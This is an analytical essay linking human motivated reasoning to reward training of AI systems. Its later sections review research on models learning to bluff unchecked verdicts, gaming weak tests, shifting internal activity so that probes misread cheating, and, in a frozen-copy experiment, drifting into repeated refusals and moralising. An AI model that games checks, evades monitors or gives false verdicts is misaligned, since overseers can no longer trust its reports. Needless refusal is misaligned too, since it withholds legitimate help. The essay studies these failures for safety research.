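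Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher scores on two widely used instruments than experts who thought they were working for the defense. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread on both sides, a difference that size means a prosecution expert would give the higher score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the experts were unbiased. Players in the injury claim disagreed about fairness by less, half a standard deviation, but the typical difference between the experts was also smaller than 0.85.

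The experts all had the same files and were randomly assigned to a side, so neither selection nor different information can explain the result. A change of standard, like the one Dunning and colleagues reported when students decided that good leaders have the students' own traits, would also be hard to fit to it. The instruments specify which items to score, so an expert can't decide that some other quality is what makes offenders dangerous. The remaining explanations are that the experts read the files differently or applied the scoring rules differently. In the terms used for Ruth, these are lopsided evidence and misapplication, and we can't tell from the scores alone which occurred.

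Some of the experts may have given their client what the client wanted, but in Medical Xpress' *Bias in the courtroom* (2013), Murrie says he believes most people in this work try to be objective. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, when Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants their scores to compare with everyone else's, the experts still didn't recognise the bias in themselves. Randy Otto, another forensic psychologist, describes the profession's attitude there as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me." Players in the injury claim reacted in the same way to a warning about bias.

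This is some evidence of sincerity, but an expert who had knowingly shaded a score would be unlikely to admit it. Offering the experts a large prize for matching an independent panel's score would have been a better test. Murrie and colleagues also report the effect among "some" experts, so the average may combine a few very partisan experts with many who were close to neutral.

The motive is also uncertain. An expert might hope that a satisfied lawyer will hire them again, but being assigned a side may be enough to bias their judgment, as it may have been for the students in the moot court.

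### How well the experts judge without a client

The experts' error counts as a local distortion only if it disappears when they have no stake. Murrie and colleagues compared the two sides only with each other, so, as with the injury claim, the gap doesn't show how well a neutral expert would have done. The participants' experience is a reason to expect competence, but not a measure of it. A better design would have each expert score some files for one side and others for the court.

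The Pennsylvania survey has the same gap, because it asked union heads and board presidents only about their own districts. If they had also listed comparable neighbours for a district at the other end of the state, and the two sides' lists had matched, that would have been good evidence that they understood comparability and misjudged it only for their own districts.

In a preliminary draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers, who knew the housing market but didn't work in securitisation, did better with their own homes than the managers did. This suggests that informed people without the managers' stake might have avoided some of their mistakes. But the lawyers were different people with different knowledge, so the result doesn't show that the managers would have judged better in another job.

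Some evidence from real disputes suggests that professionals can judge a case more objectively than the people they work for. Ashenfelter and Dahl (2005), in *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, studied final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Their data indicate that hired experts may well have moderated their clients' self-serving biases in the system's early years. Over time, nearly everyone hired an expert, and the experts served mainly to influence the arbitrator.

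Repetition seems to have made these professionals more partisan in what they did for their clients, but it may not have changed their beliefs or made their judgment worse. An agent who once told a client that the demand was too high might still think so but now keep quiet about it in front of the arbitrator.

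## Why human judgment bends in some places and not others

Forensic experts tend to favor the side that hired them, even after years of practice. But wishing they had packed an umbrella hardly ever convinces people that they did. An explanation of motivated reasoning has to account for both facts, and the lesson for AI depends on which explanation is right. If evolution gave people a special ability to deceive themselves, trained systems needn't share it, but if the habit comes from learning by reward, systems that learn by reward could easily pick it up too.

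### Persuading other people

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers first proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) develops the theory. Liars can give themselves away, and keeping up a lie takes mental effort. Someone who sincerely believes a falsehood has neither problem, and may face less retaliation if others discover the truth. People who overrate themselves also show more confidence than is warranted, which helps them socially.

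Supporters of this theory think it explains flattering beliefs better than the idea that people hold them because it feels good. According to Scientific American, they argue that feeling good doesn't by itself help anyone survive or reproduce. They add that if the purpose were to motivate people, evolution could have done so without distorting their view of reality.

In *Deception and self-deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested the theory on 288 people in Munich. Everyone took a ten-minute intelligence test, in anonymous groups of four. The experimenters then told half that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, in face-to-face interviews, that they had done well. The other half heard nothing about the interviews. Before the interviews, everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two of their group, under a payment scheme that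 made an honest answer the best strategy.

People who expected to persuade somebody put their chances at 62.0% on average, and the others put theirs at 57.8%. This difference is no longer significant at the 5% level without one person in the second group, who put their chances at only 5%. But a follow-up with 400 people found a similar difference, 60.8% against 54.4%, so the effect is probably real.

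Two people in every group of four are in the top two, so accurate beliefs would average 50%. People who didn't know of any audience were still 7.8 points too confident in the main experiment and 4.4 points in the follow-up. The prospect of persuading somebody added 4.2 and 6.4 points, about a third and three-fifths of the total overconfidence respectively. The theory could explain the rest if evolution made people slightly overconfident all the time in case an audience turns up, but it would then not predict much about when people will be biased.

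Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. They gave each contestant a hint about their performance that had a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so luck made some contestants more confident than others who had done equally well. Each contestant then used a single sentence to tell four interviewers their own chance of being in the top two. An extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about 0.32 points, partly because of the number contestants stated and partly because of how they came across. At that rate, the 4.2 extra points of confidence would raise the estimates by only 1.3 points.

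In a third of the sessions, interviewers first read a short guide to spotting liars, and contestants' confidence then seemed to make no difference. But nearly all the hints in those sessions happened to be correct, so the result is hard to interpret.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people became more overconfident when they expected to persuade others, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive. When participants could gather information about their own performance, those hoping to persuade searched in ways likely to bring flattering feedback. Evolution may explain why people want to think well of themselves, but the distortion itself comes from how they choose evidence. An AI system that chooses its own evidence could distort its judgment in the same way without that evolutionary history. A system rewarded whenever people find its answers convincing would also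 be under pressure much like the pressure von Hippel and Trivers describe.

John Wentworth argues in *Why Motivated Reasoning?* that persuasion explains only some everyday cases of motivated reasoning. It can explain why someone who gets caught up in a conversation and leaves their partner waiting two hours for a lift comes to believe this was reasonable, since the belief will help in the argument that follows. But it doesn't explain why people insist they did nothing wrong when an apology would plainly get them a better result.

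### Beliefs that people value

In *Mindful Economics*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2016) treat beliefs as goods that people consume and invest in. Some beliefs are pleasant, such as the hope of a long and healthy life. Others are useful, such as the confidence that keeps a student working or a belief that helps someone persuade other people. People weigh the value of a belief against the harm from the mistakes it will lead to, usually without realising it.

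The model has three stages. First, a person receives good or bad news. They can register bad news accurately, ignore it, forget it or remember it as better than it was. Next, they live with the resulting belief and act on it. Finally, they learn the truth and bear the consequences of any mistakes. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a shopkeeper sees signs that the shop will fail within a year, and a year of hope is worth $5,000 to them. Denial leaves the shopkeeper better off if staying open would lose $3,000, but worse off if it would lose $8,000.

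This would explain why people are careless about politics, where one voter's mistaken opinion almost never changes the result of an election. It also fits the fact that many people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a free and accurate test. Some people even produce their own reassuring evidence. Someone with worrying symptoms, for example, may take on a strenuous activity partly to prove that nothing is wrong.

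Denial can also spread through a group. If colleagues will make a disaster worse by ignoring the danger, the truth becomes more painful to admit, so each person has more reason to ignore it too. Bénabou and Tirole think this helps explain why mortgage managers bought houses at the height of the bubble. It may, though the evidence on the managers' workplaces was inconclusive.

Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from self-serving errors. Bénabou and Tirole describe research by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which the people who scored highest on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking made fewer of these errors than others on politically neutral questions, but more on charged subjects such as gun control and climate change. Their judgment was distorted on particular subjects despite their strong general abilities.

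If Bénabou and Tirole are right, a belief is at risk of distortion when holding it is worth something in itself. Most rewards for AI systems depend on what the system does, but a reward based on a concept readout depends on the system's internal verdict. This gives the verdict a value of its own, so training could favour it even if the system didn't find it comforting.

### How reward could reach beliefs

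Steven Byrnes thinks that motivated reasoning is a natural side effect of the way brains learn. The account in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* goes step by step:

1. The brain constantly predicts what it is about to see, hear and feel, and corrects its world model when a prediction is wrong.
2. Reward trains something else, which is the brain's sense of how good or bad each thought and plan is. Byrnes calls this assessment *valence*. The brain tends to keep thoughts with positive valence and drop those with negative valence.
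3. Reward therefore can't write a belief straight into the world model. Someone who opens their wallet hoping to find it full of cash sees that it isn't, and their belief changes whether they like it or not.
4. But people choose what to look at, what to read and what to think about. Valence guides those choices, and the choices determine what evidence the world model learns from.

Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent. They can't make themselves believe it by willpower alone, but they can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the first fifty, and avoid thinking about how they found them. Their world model then learns from those stories in the normal way, and they end up sincerely believing it. This fits Kunda's view that people need a case they can accept in order to believe what they want to believe.

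People don't need to plan any of this. They learn from experience that taking a good counterargument seriously often leads to doubt, and if they dislike the doubt, they come to dislike the argument before they have read it. Similarly, an engineer can happily spend an hour thinking of ways to make a design work, because success is pleasant to think about, but soon gives up looking for ways it could fail. This would explain why players in the injury claim apparently gave little thought to the weaknesses in their own case until somebody asked them to list them.

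On Byrnes's account, practice cures motivated reasoning only when people get feedback on their accuracy, which is why the bias doesn't appear everywhere. People who wrongly believe they have packed an umbrella soon get wet and learn to check. Someone who claims too much credit may never find out. Forensic experts probably don't learn enough from their mistakes either, because an offender's later behaviour may take years to show whether a score was right, and the expert may never hear about it.

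Byrnes admits that people don't always avoid unpleasant thoughts. A parent whose child is late home, for example, may imagine one disaster after another. Byrnes suggests that anxiety, like an itch, holds a person's attention on a subject whether or not they want to think about it. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because the account can now explain both people who avoid an unpleasant thought and people who can't stop thinking it, without a clear way to predict which will happen.

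### Liking as part of a concept

Byrnes describes a second route from reward to belief, and it matters more for evaluative concepts. The brain groups things that resemble each other, and Byrnes thinks one of the features it compares is how good or bad they feel. This hardly affects the concept of a bird, because someone who dislikes hummingbirds still counts them as birds. The effect is much larger for concepts like "flourishing", "contamination" or "cult".

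Byrnes imagines someone who likes religion in general but dislikes Scientology, and says that Scientology isn't really a religion. This person need not be lying or wrong about any facts. To them, Scientology just doesn't seem to belong in a category they think well of. Ruth would be doing something similar if she decided her colleague was only "helping out".

If Byrnes is right, people's wishes can affect a concept itself as well as the evidence they apply it to, and the concepts that researchers most want to use as rewards are the most exposed to this influence. An AI system that formed its concepts this way might come to treat earning reward as one of the signs of an honest answer.

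But the evidence for this second route is weak. In a study from 2000 that Byrnes discusses, Finucane and colleagues gave people a short text arguing, for example, that a technology had large benefits. Readers tended to judge the technology less risky as well, as if liking it had changed their view of the facts. Byrnes points out, however, that people asked "how beneficial are food preservatives?" may take the question to mean "are they good, all things considered?" They would then be answering a different question, and their beliefs about risk would not be distorted. Liking something can also be real evidence about its other qualities, since a company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes good tyres too.

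Byrnes guesses that any AI able to direct its own thinking will be prone to some motivated reasoning. Byrnes exempts systems that can't choose what to think about or learn from, such as GPT-4, but doubts that they could ever do innovative science. Language models have since learned to direct long chains of reasoning and decide what to look up, so motivated reasoning could now affect which evidence they choose. They may also be more susceptible than people, if Byrnes's 2026 post is right that they lack the brain's separation between learning from prediction and learning from reward.

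Byrnes is fairly unworried about this because he thinks a very capable AI should see the value of accurate beliefs and learn habits that correct the bias. Kahan's results are a reason to worry more, since the most able people in his studies presumably valued accuracy too, yet were more biased on the subjects they cared about.

### Two planners and partly trainable brains

Wentworth suggests that people have two planning systems. The older one looks for whatever will feel good soon, while the newer one considers reputation and the long term. For example, when the newer system selects going to bed, the older one tries out thoughts until one gets the decision postponed. On this account, motivated reasoning persists even though it doesn't benefit people, because evolution hasn't had time to make the two systems work together.

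One commenter on the post compared this to reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The comparison fits because decoupling also involves a search for whatever will satisfy an evaluator. Another commenter objected that gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket without any obvious short-term benefit, unless the belief itself is the benefit. If such beliefs count as benefits, Wentworth's idea would be close to Bénabou and Tirole's. Byrnes doubted in the comments that the bias is recent, and asked how anyone could tell whether a dog or a mouse engages in motivated reasoning.

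Scott Alexander's version in Astral Codex Ten starts from the point that reward must not be able to train eyesight. Someone with an injured foot learns from the pain to walk differently. If eyesight learned the same way, a person who found the sight of a lion unpleasant would learn not to see lions, and would then fail to escape them. So Alexander supposes that reward trains the parts of the brain that control behaviour but not the parts that perceive. Some behaviour serves perception, such as turning to check whether a yellowish shape is a lion, and reward could discourage it. Alexander speculates that thinking about politics or taxes uses a mixture of brain systems, some of which reward can train.

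Alexander allows reward some influence over how strongly people respond to a fact they already have, whereas Byrnes mostly confines that influence to which facts they seek out and think about. Researchers could test this difference. All three accounts are hypotheses from blog posts, and none includes an experiment.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Effect of accuracy feedback | Self-deception when alone | Bias that brings no social gain |
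|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Reduces bias if listeners can check the claim | Weak, or left over from dealing with others | Weak |
| Valued beliefs | Reduces bias when errors cost more or comfort won't last | Wherever a belief is pleasant or useful | Expected |
| Byrnes | Teaches people to check, in the areas where feedback comes | Expected | Expected |
| Wentworth | Helps the long-term planner to spot the tricks | Wherever there is a short-term reward | Expected, even when the bias does harm |
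| Alexander | Limits bias when the evidence arrives unasked | Expected | Expected |

Persuasion can't be the whole explanation. Engelmann and colleagues threatened participants with electric shocks, and the participants leaned towards the answer that meant no shock, even though they had nobody to persuade and lost money by misreading the patterns. In a study described by Bénabou and Tirole, Chew, Huang and Xiaojian showed people questions from an IQ test the people had taken two months earlier, and paid them to remember how they had done. Two of the questions were ones nobody had seen before, yet 56% of people "remembered" answering them correctly and 9% remembered answering them wrongly. Some may have guessed that they had got them right, a sensible guess for someone who usually does. But it is hard to see how false memories could have helped them persuade anybody.

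The shock experiment also poses a problem for Alexander and Byrnes. It seems to show wishes influencing a simple visual judgment, which Alexander would expect to be protected. Byrnes's account seems to require that people choose where to look, but participants only glimpsed each pattern and had almost no time to do so. They could, however, have settled on the comfortable answer as soon as it came to mind, without thinking further about what they had seen.

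Drobner's *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* (2022) tested accuracy feedback more directly. Participants took a 15-question IQ quiz and stated how likely they were to hold each rank in a group of four. Drobner then told some participants that they would learn their true rank by the end of the experiment, and told the rest that they wouldn't. All participants then received imperfect hints about their rank and stated their beliefs again.

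People who didn't expect to learn the truth responded more to good news than to bad, while people who expected to learn it treated the two alike. Those who didn't expect to learn it also changed their view of the test, rating it as more important for success at university and work if their hints had been good. This resembles the flattering definitions that Dunning and colleagues reported. Like the uneven response to news, it disappeared when people expected to learn the truth.

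Drobner thinks this could help explain why psychologists have found more optimism than economists have. Drobner lists 15 studies in psychology and neuroscience, of which 14 found optimism, and all 15 used questions about future events that the experiment could never settle. But many of those studies used the method that makes unbiased people look optimistic, so they are weak evidence about the effect of expected feedback. Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023) reproduced Drobner's results from the original data, but several of the main estimates lost statistical significance when they excluded participants who had made basic errors in revising their beliefs, so the finding needs a larger replication.

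Drobner's result, if it holds up, fits Bénabou and Tirole's account better than Byrnes's. The participants had no time to develop a habit of checking, and just knowing whether they would later find out the truth was enough to change how they responded to the hints. But if people weigh the comfort of a belief against the consequences of being wrong, higher pay for accuracy should also reduce the bias, and it did little for Engelmann's participants. Expecting to find out doesn't always help either, since Engelmann's participants knew that any shock would come within seconds and were still biased.

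No experiment described here separates the two explanations cleanly. One way to try would be to give people months of quick feedback on a judgment in which they had a stake, then stop the feedback and see whether the bias returned. If people weigh the comfort of a belief against the harm of being wrong, the bias should return as soon as errors do little harm again. If Byrnes is right, the habit of checking should last for a while. The same question arises for an AI system that developers correct during training and then deploy where nobody checks its answers.

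## Whether wide use protects a concept during reward training

The entanglement reply depends on the balance between two pressures. Reward pushes a system towards flattering verdicts, while the mistakes those verdicts cause in its other work push it away from them. Even if both pressures are real, the distortion can still be large. Some simple arithmetic helps show where they balance.

### A small model of the costs

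The model below and its numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose a system uses its concept of honesty in many cases, and training rewards a high honesty score in a fraction f of them. Let d be the distortion, or how much more honest the system rates an answer than it really is. In each rewarded case, every unit of distortion earns a reward of r. Distortion also causes mistakes, which do kd²/2 of harm per case. A tiny distortion therefore does almost no harm, but doubling it quadruples the harm.

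Suppose first that the distortion is the same in every case. Averaged over all cases, it earns frd and costs kd²/2. A little more distortion earns fr per unit and costs kd per unit, so training stops increasing it when the two are equal:

d = fr / k

With r = 1, f = 0.01 and k = 10, the distortion settles at 0.001. The entanglement reply holds here. Distorting the concept helps the system in one case out of a hundred but harms it in all hundred, so the more widely the system uses the concept, the less the reward can distort it.

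Now suppose that the distortion affects only the rewarded cases, where mistakes cost k_s instead of k. It earns frd and costs fk_sd²/2. The fraction f appears on both sides and cancels out:

d = r / k_s

If mistakes are penalized as heavily in the rewarded cases as anywhere else, the distortion is now 0.1, a hundred times larger. If they are penalized only a tenth as heavily, perhaps because people rarely check those cases, it is 1.0. The formula no longer includes the other 99 cases, so only accuracy feedback on the rewarded cases reduces the local distortion, however many other uses the concept has.

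This assumes that the system can distinguish rewarded cases from others without any penalty. If doing so carries a fixed penalty g, for example because it uses some of the network's capacity, the local distortion is worthwhile only if its net gain, fr²/(2k_s), is greater than g.

| Distortion | Cost of mistakes | Size | Net gain before g |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every case | k = 10 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
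| In rewarded cases only | k_s = 10 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| In rewarded cases only | k_s = 1 | 1.0 | 0.005 |

When g is 0.001, the largest distortion is worth having but the middle one isn't. The fraction f matters again because a system gains little by separating out rare cases.

Wide use also has to be part of the training. If developers finish with a phase of only rewarded cases, f is 1 and the two formulas give the same answer. The system may still need its concept of honesty for novels and negotiations, but its mistakes there can't counteract the distortion if training no longer includes those cases.

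The model describes where training would settle, but real training may stop long before that. The model also describes people poorly. It implies that a bias should shrink when people have more to lose from mistakes, but when Engelmann and colleagues offered some participants eighty times as much for accuracy, their wishful thinking stayed the same.

### A reward for verdicts that nobody checks

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested what happens when only one of two possible verdicts is checked before it is rewarded. In their main task, a small language model read some facts and rules and said whether a statement followed from them. The model got a reward for "it follows" even without a valid proof. It could get a larger reward for "it doesn't follow", but only if it also listed everything that did follow and a checking program accepted the list. So when a statement didn't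 follow, the model could falsely say that it did and be sure of a reward, or answer honestly and risk getting nothing.

Suppose a bluff earns a reward of 1 and an accepted honest answer earns 1.39. A model whose lists pass 66% of the time averages 0.92 by being honest, so it should learn to bluff. If its lists pass 77% of the time, honesty averages 1.07 and should last. Bottman and Oblomkov ran both versions three times. The weaker model ended up honest on 20–47% of the puzzles where it could bluff. The stronger one, the same model after extra training on fully checked answers, ended up honest on 78–82%. They also tried other puzzles, two models that looked for bugs in programs, and a model that could say "I don't know" to maths problems. Honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run in which it initially earned more than bluffing.

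This supports the second formula, in which the balance of reward and checking in the rewarded cases decides the outcome. But the cost model treats the effect of checking on reward as fixed, and here it changed during training. For comparison, the researchers ran a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the rate the model's lists had passed the checker at the start. With honesty earning 5% less than bluffing, honesty collapsed in all four lottery runs. It also fell sharply at first in all four runs with the real checker, but then recovered to 68–85%. The checker rewarded only valid lists, so the model got better at making them, until honesty earned more than bluffing.

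The program-checking models had to say whether a program was correct or buggy, and received more reward for "buggy" if they gave an input that made the program fail. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model on buggy programs alone, the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to zero within 30 steps. In a run that included correct programs, the share ended at 79%, even though the reward for "buggy" was considerably higher in that run. Mistakes on correct programs did keep the verdict from shifting, as the entanglement reply implies, but only when training included those programs.

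Before the training on logic puzzles, the researchers also fitted a probe to tell from the model's activity whether a statement followed. They then applied the same probe to ten models that had learned to bluff. Given one statement that followed and one that didn't, the probe still scored the one that followed higher 92–99% of the time. But the statements that didn't follow scored so much higher than before that the probe, with its original cutoff, now classed 55–98% of them as following.

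So the models could still tell the two kinds apart while giving a verdict that ignored the difference, somewhat like the law students who predicted the judge's decision even-handedly but still called a self-serving sum fair. The shift in the scores is harder to interpret. The original model nearly always answered these puzzles truthfully, so a probe fitted to it may have picked up both what was true and what the model was about to answer. If so, some of the shift only reflects the new answers. Either way, the probe played no part in the reward, so a readout can become misleading even if nobody trains against it.

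### How often anybody checks

Developers can't check everything, so the average penalty for a mistake in a rewarded case depends on how likely someone is to catch it. In the cost model, if the penalty for a caught mistake is 10 and checks catch one mistake in ten, the average penalty is 1, which gives the largest distortion in the table.

The choice of cases to check can matter more than the number. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems graded by a weak test. The model had already learned to game this test in about a quarter of its attempts. The researchers could run a stronger test on up to a third of the answers that passed the weak one. When they picked those answers at random, the model gamed the weak test in 46–56% of its attempts by the end of training. When they started with the problems that had the fewest passing attempts,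 gaming fell almost to zero within about ten steps, with far fewer checks.

This worked because the training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that beat the average. If nearly every other attempt fails, a gamed answer scores far above the average and training reinforces it strongly, so catching it there helps most. But checking these problems first worked no better than checking random ones when the penalty only lowered a caught answer's reward to that of an honest failure.

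Developers have to look for these errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what developers ordinarily observe during training is not, in general, enough to identify which rewarded answers are wrong. Audits can supply the missing information, and they reduce the errors as long as the correction outweighs the pressure from the reward. This condition resembles the balance in the cost model.

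A checker doesn't have to be perfect, though. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed training with a checker that makes random mistakes. They found that the outcome depends on whether the checker passes right answers more often than wrong ones. If it passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, training still eliminates the wrong ones, only more slowly. Wrong answers come to dominate if it passes 30% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. In their experiments on programming problems, the switch between favouring right and wrong answers came at the predicted point.

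This is encouraging only if it holds in every kind of case. A checker could favour right answers on average and still favour wrong ones on a particular subject. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training with weak tests in which the overall results looked harmless and errors didn't multiply. But nearly half of the reward that the tests wrongly let through went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance. Engelmann and colleagues' participants had a similar problem. Their average accuracy barely fell, but they misread the patterns they feared.

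The human precedent looks weaker here than it did in the experiments. Ruth and the forensic experts seldom get feedback on their verdicts, whereas developers can decide how often to check a system's rewarded verdicts and can check the same kind of case thousands of times. But a reward based on an internal concept is most attractive where checking takes a lot of work, so the cases that most need checks may get the fewest.

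### Why brains might be better protected

Steven Byrnes argues in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* that brains partly escape the problem. His example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. So something in the brain seems to read a belief from the world model and turn it into reward, which is roughly what the AI proposals would do with a probe. If rewarding a mind by its own concepts always ruined the readout, compassion ought to have stopped working.

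Byrnes thinks it survives because reward trains people's desires but can't directly change their beliefs, as with the person who opens an empty wallet. Feeling bad at the thought of a suffering friend can change what a person wants to do, but it doesn't directly change the belief that the friend is suffering.

In a language model, the same parameters store knowledge and produce behaviour. Reward training can adjust any of them, including those that produce the activity a readout measures.

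The human precedent is in one way stronger than it looks if Byrnes is right that reward can reach people's beliefs only indirectly, by influencing what they look at and think about. People misjudge their own cases despite this protection, so a system without it should be at least as vulnerable, other things being equal.

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* suggests a second protection. The brain may learn to recognise other people's feelings from people who are physically present, and stop adjusting that ability when nobody is there. This would explain why people don't unlearn compassion by thinking about distant strangers whose suffering never affects them. The neuroscience is speculative, but engineers could copy the idea by allowing a readout to change only in chosen situations.

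#### The correction

On 13 February 2026, after a discussion with Rhys Gould, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off a lie-detecting probe and one that doesn't. Learning to predict the world wouldn't create or favour the second plan. But if the system ever happens to act on that plan, reward will make it do so more often. If a partly similar plan also earns some reward, reward could lead the system to the second plan in stages. Keeping beliefs and desires apart therefore stops reward from directly rewriting what the system knows, but reward can still select behaviour that the probe misses.

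Byrnes still thinks this arrangement is much less obviously doomed than training a language model on a readout, because reward can't directly invent the second plan. In their analysis of language models, Rad and colleagues similarly conclude that reward can't create a kind of answer the model has no chance of giving. This is only limited reassurance, because a large model has at least a small chance of giving an enormous range of answers, and training can make a rare one common.

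#### Byrnes's answer to the entanglement reply

The commenter who gave the short version of the entanglement reply thought that compassion might last because an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful. Byrnes answered that usefulness protects the model but not its link to anything else. Even in people, the link between an accurate belief and their desires can weaken or disappear.

In Byrnes's main example, many autistic adults understand perfectly well that somebody is angry but don't have the usual instant reaction to the anger. Some become better than average at predicting other people. Byrnes thinks they find some automatic social reactions, such as the one to eye contact, so overwhelming that they learn in early childhood to avoid triggering them. This is Byrnes's own conjecture about autism and shouldn't count as evidence, but it illustrates the logical point that knowing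 what somebody feels is different from reacting to it.

The cost model assumed that the system could raise its score only by distorting a concept it needs elsewhere. If training can instead change the link between the concept and the score, the system's other abilities are hardly harmed, and k might be 0.01 instead of 10. Even a shift that affects every case then reaches 0.01 × 1 / 0.01, or 1.0, which is as large as the worst local distortion in the table. Entanglement therefore does not protect against this kind of shift.

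The commenter accepted the answer and said that the real problem was how to separate beliefs from desires in an AI system. Another commenter suggested letting such rewards adjust only the parameters responsible for desires, but added that nobody knows whether a language model has any.

### How reward reaches the readout

Byrnes's contrast between brains and language models is probably too sharp. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a forum post that reviews the experiments, points out that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't send gradients through the reward. The reward determines only which of the model's attempts become more likely. So training can't directly adjust the activity behind a particular dishonest answer until the probe scores it as honest. The activity can still change as a side effect of changes in behaviour, and this happens in reward training even without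 a probe.

Developers can also choose to let the gradient run through the probe, and this seems to make a large difference. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a model on number puzzles whose answers were in a file it had been told not to open. They penalised internal activity associated with opening the file. Every version of the penalty nearly eliminated the cheating. When the gradient could run through the probe's score, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%, but otherwise it stayed at 87–90%.

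A newly fitted probe reached 97–98% in every version, so the information about cheating was still there, but the original probe no longer tracked it. Byrnes described this outcome to the commenter, although in this experiment the model had also stopped cheating.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives an argument that rewards without that gradient might work fairly well. It describes 32 hypothetical attempts at a task, half honest and half cheating, judged by an accurate probe. If the probe misses, say, one of the 16 cheats, 16 of the 17 attempts it approves are honest. The reward mostly reinforces honesty, because most of the difference in scores comes from real differences in honesty.

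I'd expect this to hold only if honest attempts are reasonably common to begin with.

Suppose only one of the 32 attempts is honest and the probe misses two of the 31 cheats. The probe is about as accurate as before, but now two of the three attempts it approves are dishonest. So the same probe could be a good source of reward on easy problems and a bad one on problems the system can rarely solve honestly. The post's author also accepts that the argument probably fails for a superintelligent system that deliberately works against the probe.

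#### Reading from a frozen copy

Another option is to take the readout from a frozen copy of the original model, as Prasad and colleagues did for their hallucination rewards. People have no real equivalent, though the financial advisers who chose an investment before hearing about their bonus come close. In the comments under *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, its author ranks a frozen copy above an ordinary probe reward, and Byrnes's separation of beliefs from values above both. However, the author expects that separation to be quite hard to achieve in language models.

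A frozen copy considerably weakens the comparison with motivated reasoning, because the concept that determines the reward is no longer part of the model being trained. This is more like asking an outsider to judge Ruth's claim, though Ruth could still learn what impresses the outsider. In another experiment by Fel and colleagues, the reward was based on a frozen copy's concept of harmfulness. Training greatly reduced harmful answers, but when it went on for long enough, the models started producing long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the copy scored as harmless. The copy's concept hadn't changed, and the answers may well have been harmless by its standards, but they weren't very useful.

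A frozen copy also does not keep the trained system's own concept accurate. Developers who want to know what the trained system considers honest will have to check that separately.

### Telling the rewarded cases apart

Ruth knows at once whether a quarrel over credit involves her, so her g in the cost model is close to zero. For an AI system, g could be much higher. If nothing in the rewarded cases distinguishes them from other cases, the system can't distort its judgment in the rewarded cases alone.

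Some evidence suggests that language models don't easily separate cases. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on many unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and didn't find a strong example. The bad behaviour spread, though unevenly across subjects. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why it spreads, and the usual measure can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

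This gives some support to the entanglement reply, since a distortion that spreads will cause mistakes that training can correct. However, training put little pressure on these models to keep the bad behaviour local. Their training examples all came from the narrow task, so training never penalised bad behaviour on other subjects. The results show that models don't separate cases by default, but they leave open whether models could do so if training rewarded it.

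The choice of rewarded cases also matters. If developers reward a chat model for the honesty of its own answers, all the rewarded cases are text that the model wrote. Chat models normally receive conversations with markers that show which turns are theirs and which are the user's, so from the start they have the information they would need to treat their own answers as a special case, much as Ruth does.

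The program-checking models give a hint of what happens when mistakes elsewhere reduce reward. In the runs where Bottman and Oblomkov gave the most reward for "buggy", the two models at first applied that verdict to correct programs too, and within 40 steps they were calling only 13% and 30% of correct programs correct. But the training also rewarded right answers on correct programs, and by step 100 the figures had recovered to 45% and 52%. The models seem to have been slowly learning to call programs "buggy" only where that verdict was rewarded.

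In that experiment "buggy" was the right answer for the rewarded programs, so telling the two kinds apart was an improvement. If the rewarded verdict were wrong, the system would face the same pressure to avoid mistakes in the other cases. It could do that either by giving up the distortion or by confining it to the cases where it is rewarded.

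## Experiments on language models under reward

Rewarding a language model for its answers can change how it argues for them. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in five settings. In one, the model earned reward for complying with harmful requests, such as how to rob a bank. In each of the other four, it advised on a choice and earned reward for always recommending the same kind of option, which was either the safe one, the risky one, the immediate payoff or the delayed payoff. The model wrote out its reasoning before every answer, but the reward didn't depend on that reasoning, apart from a penalty for getting the format wrong.

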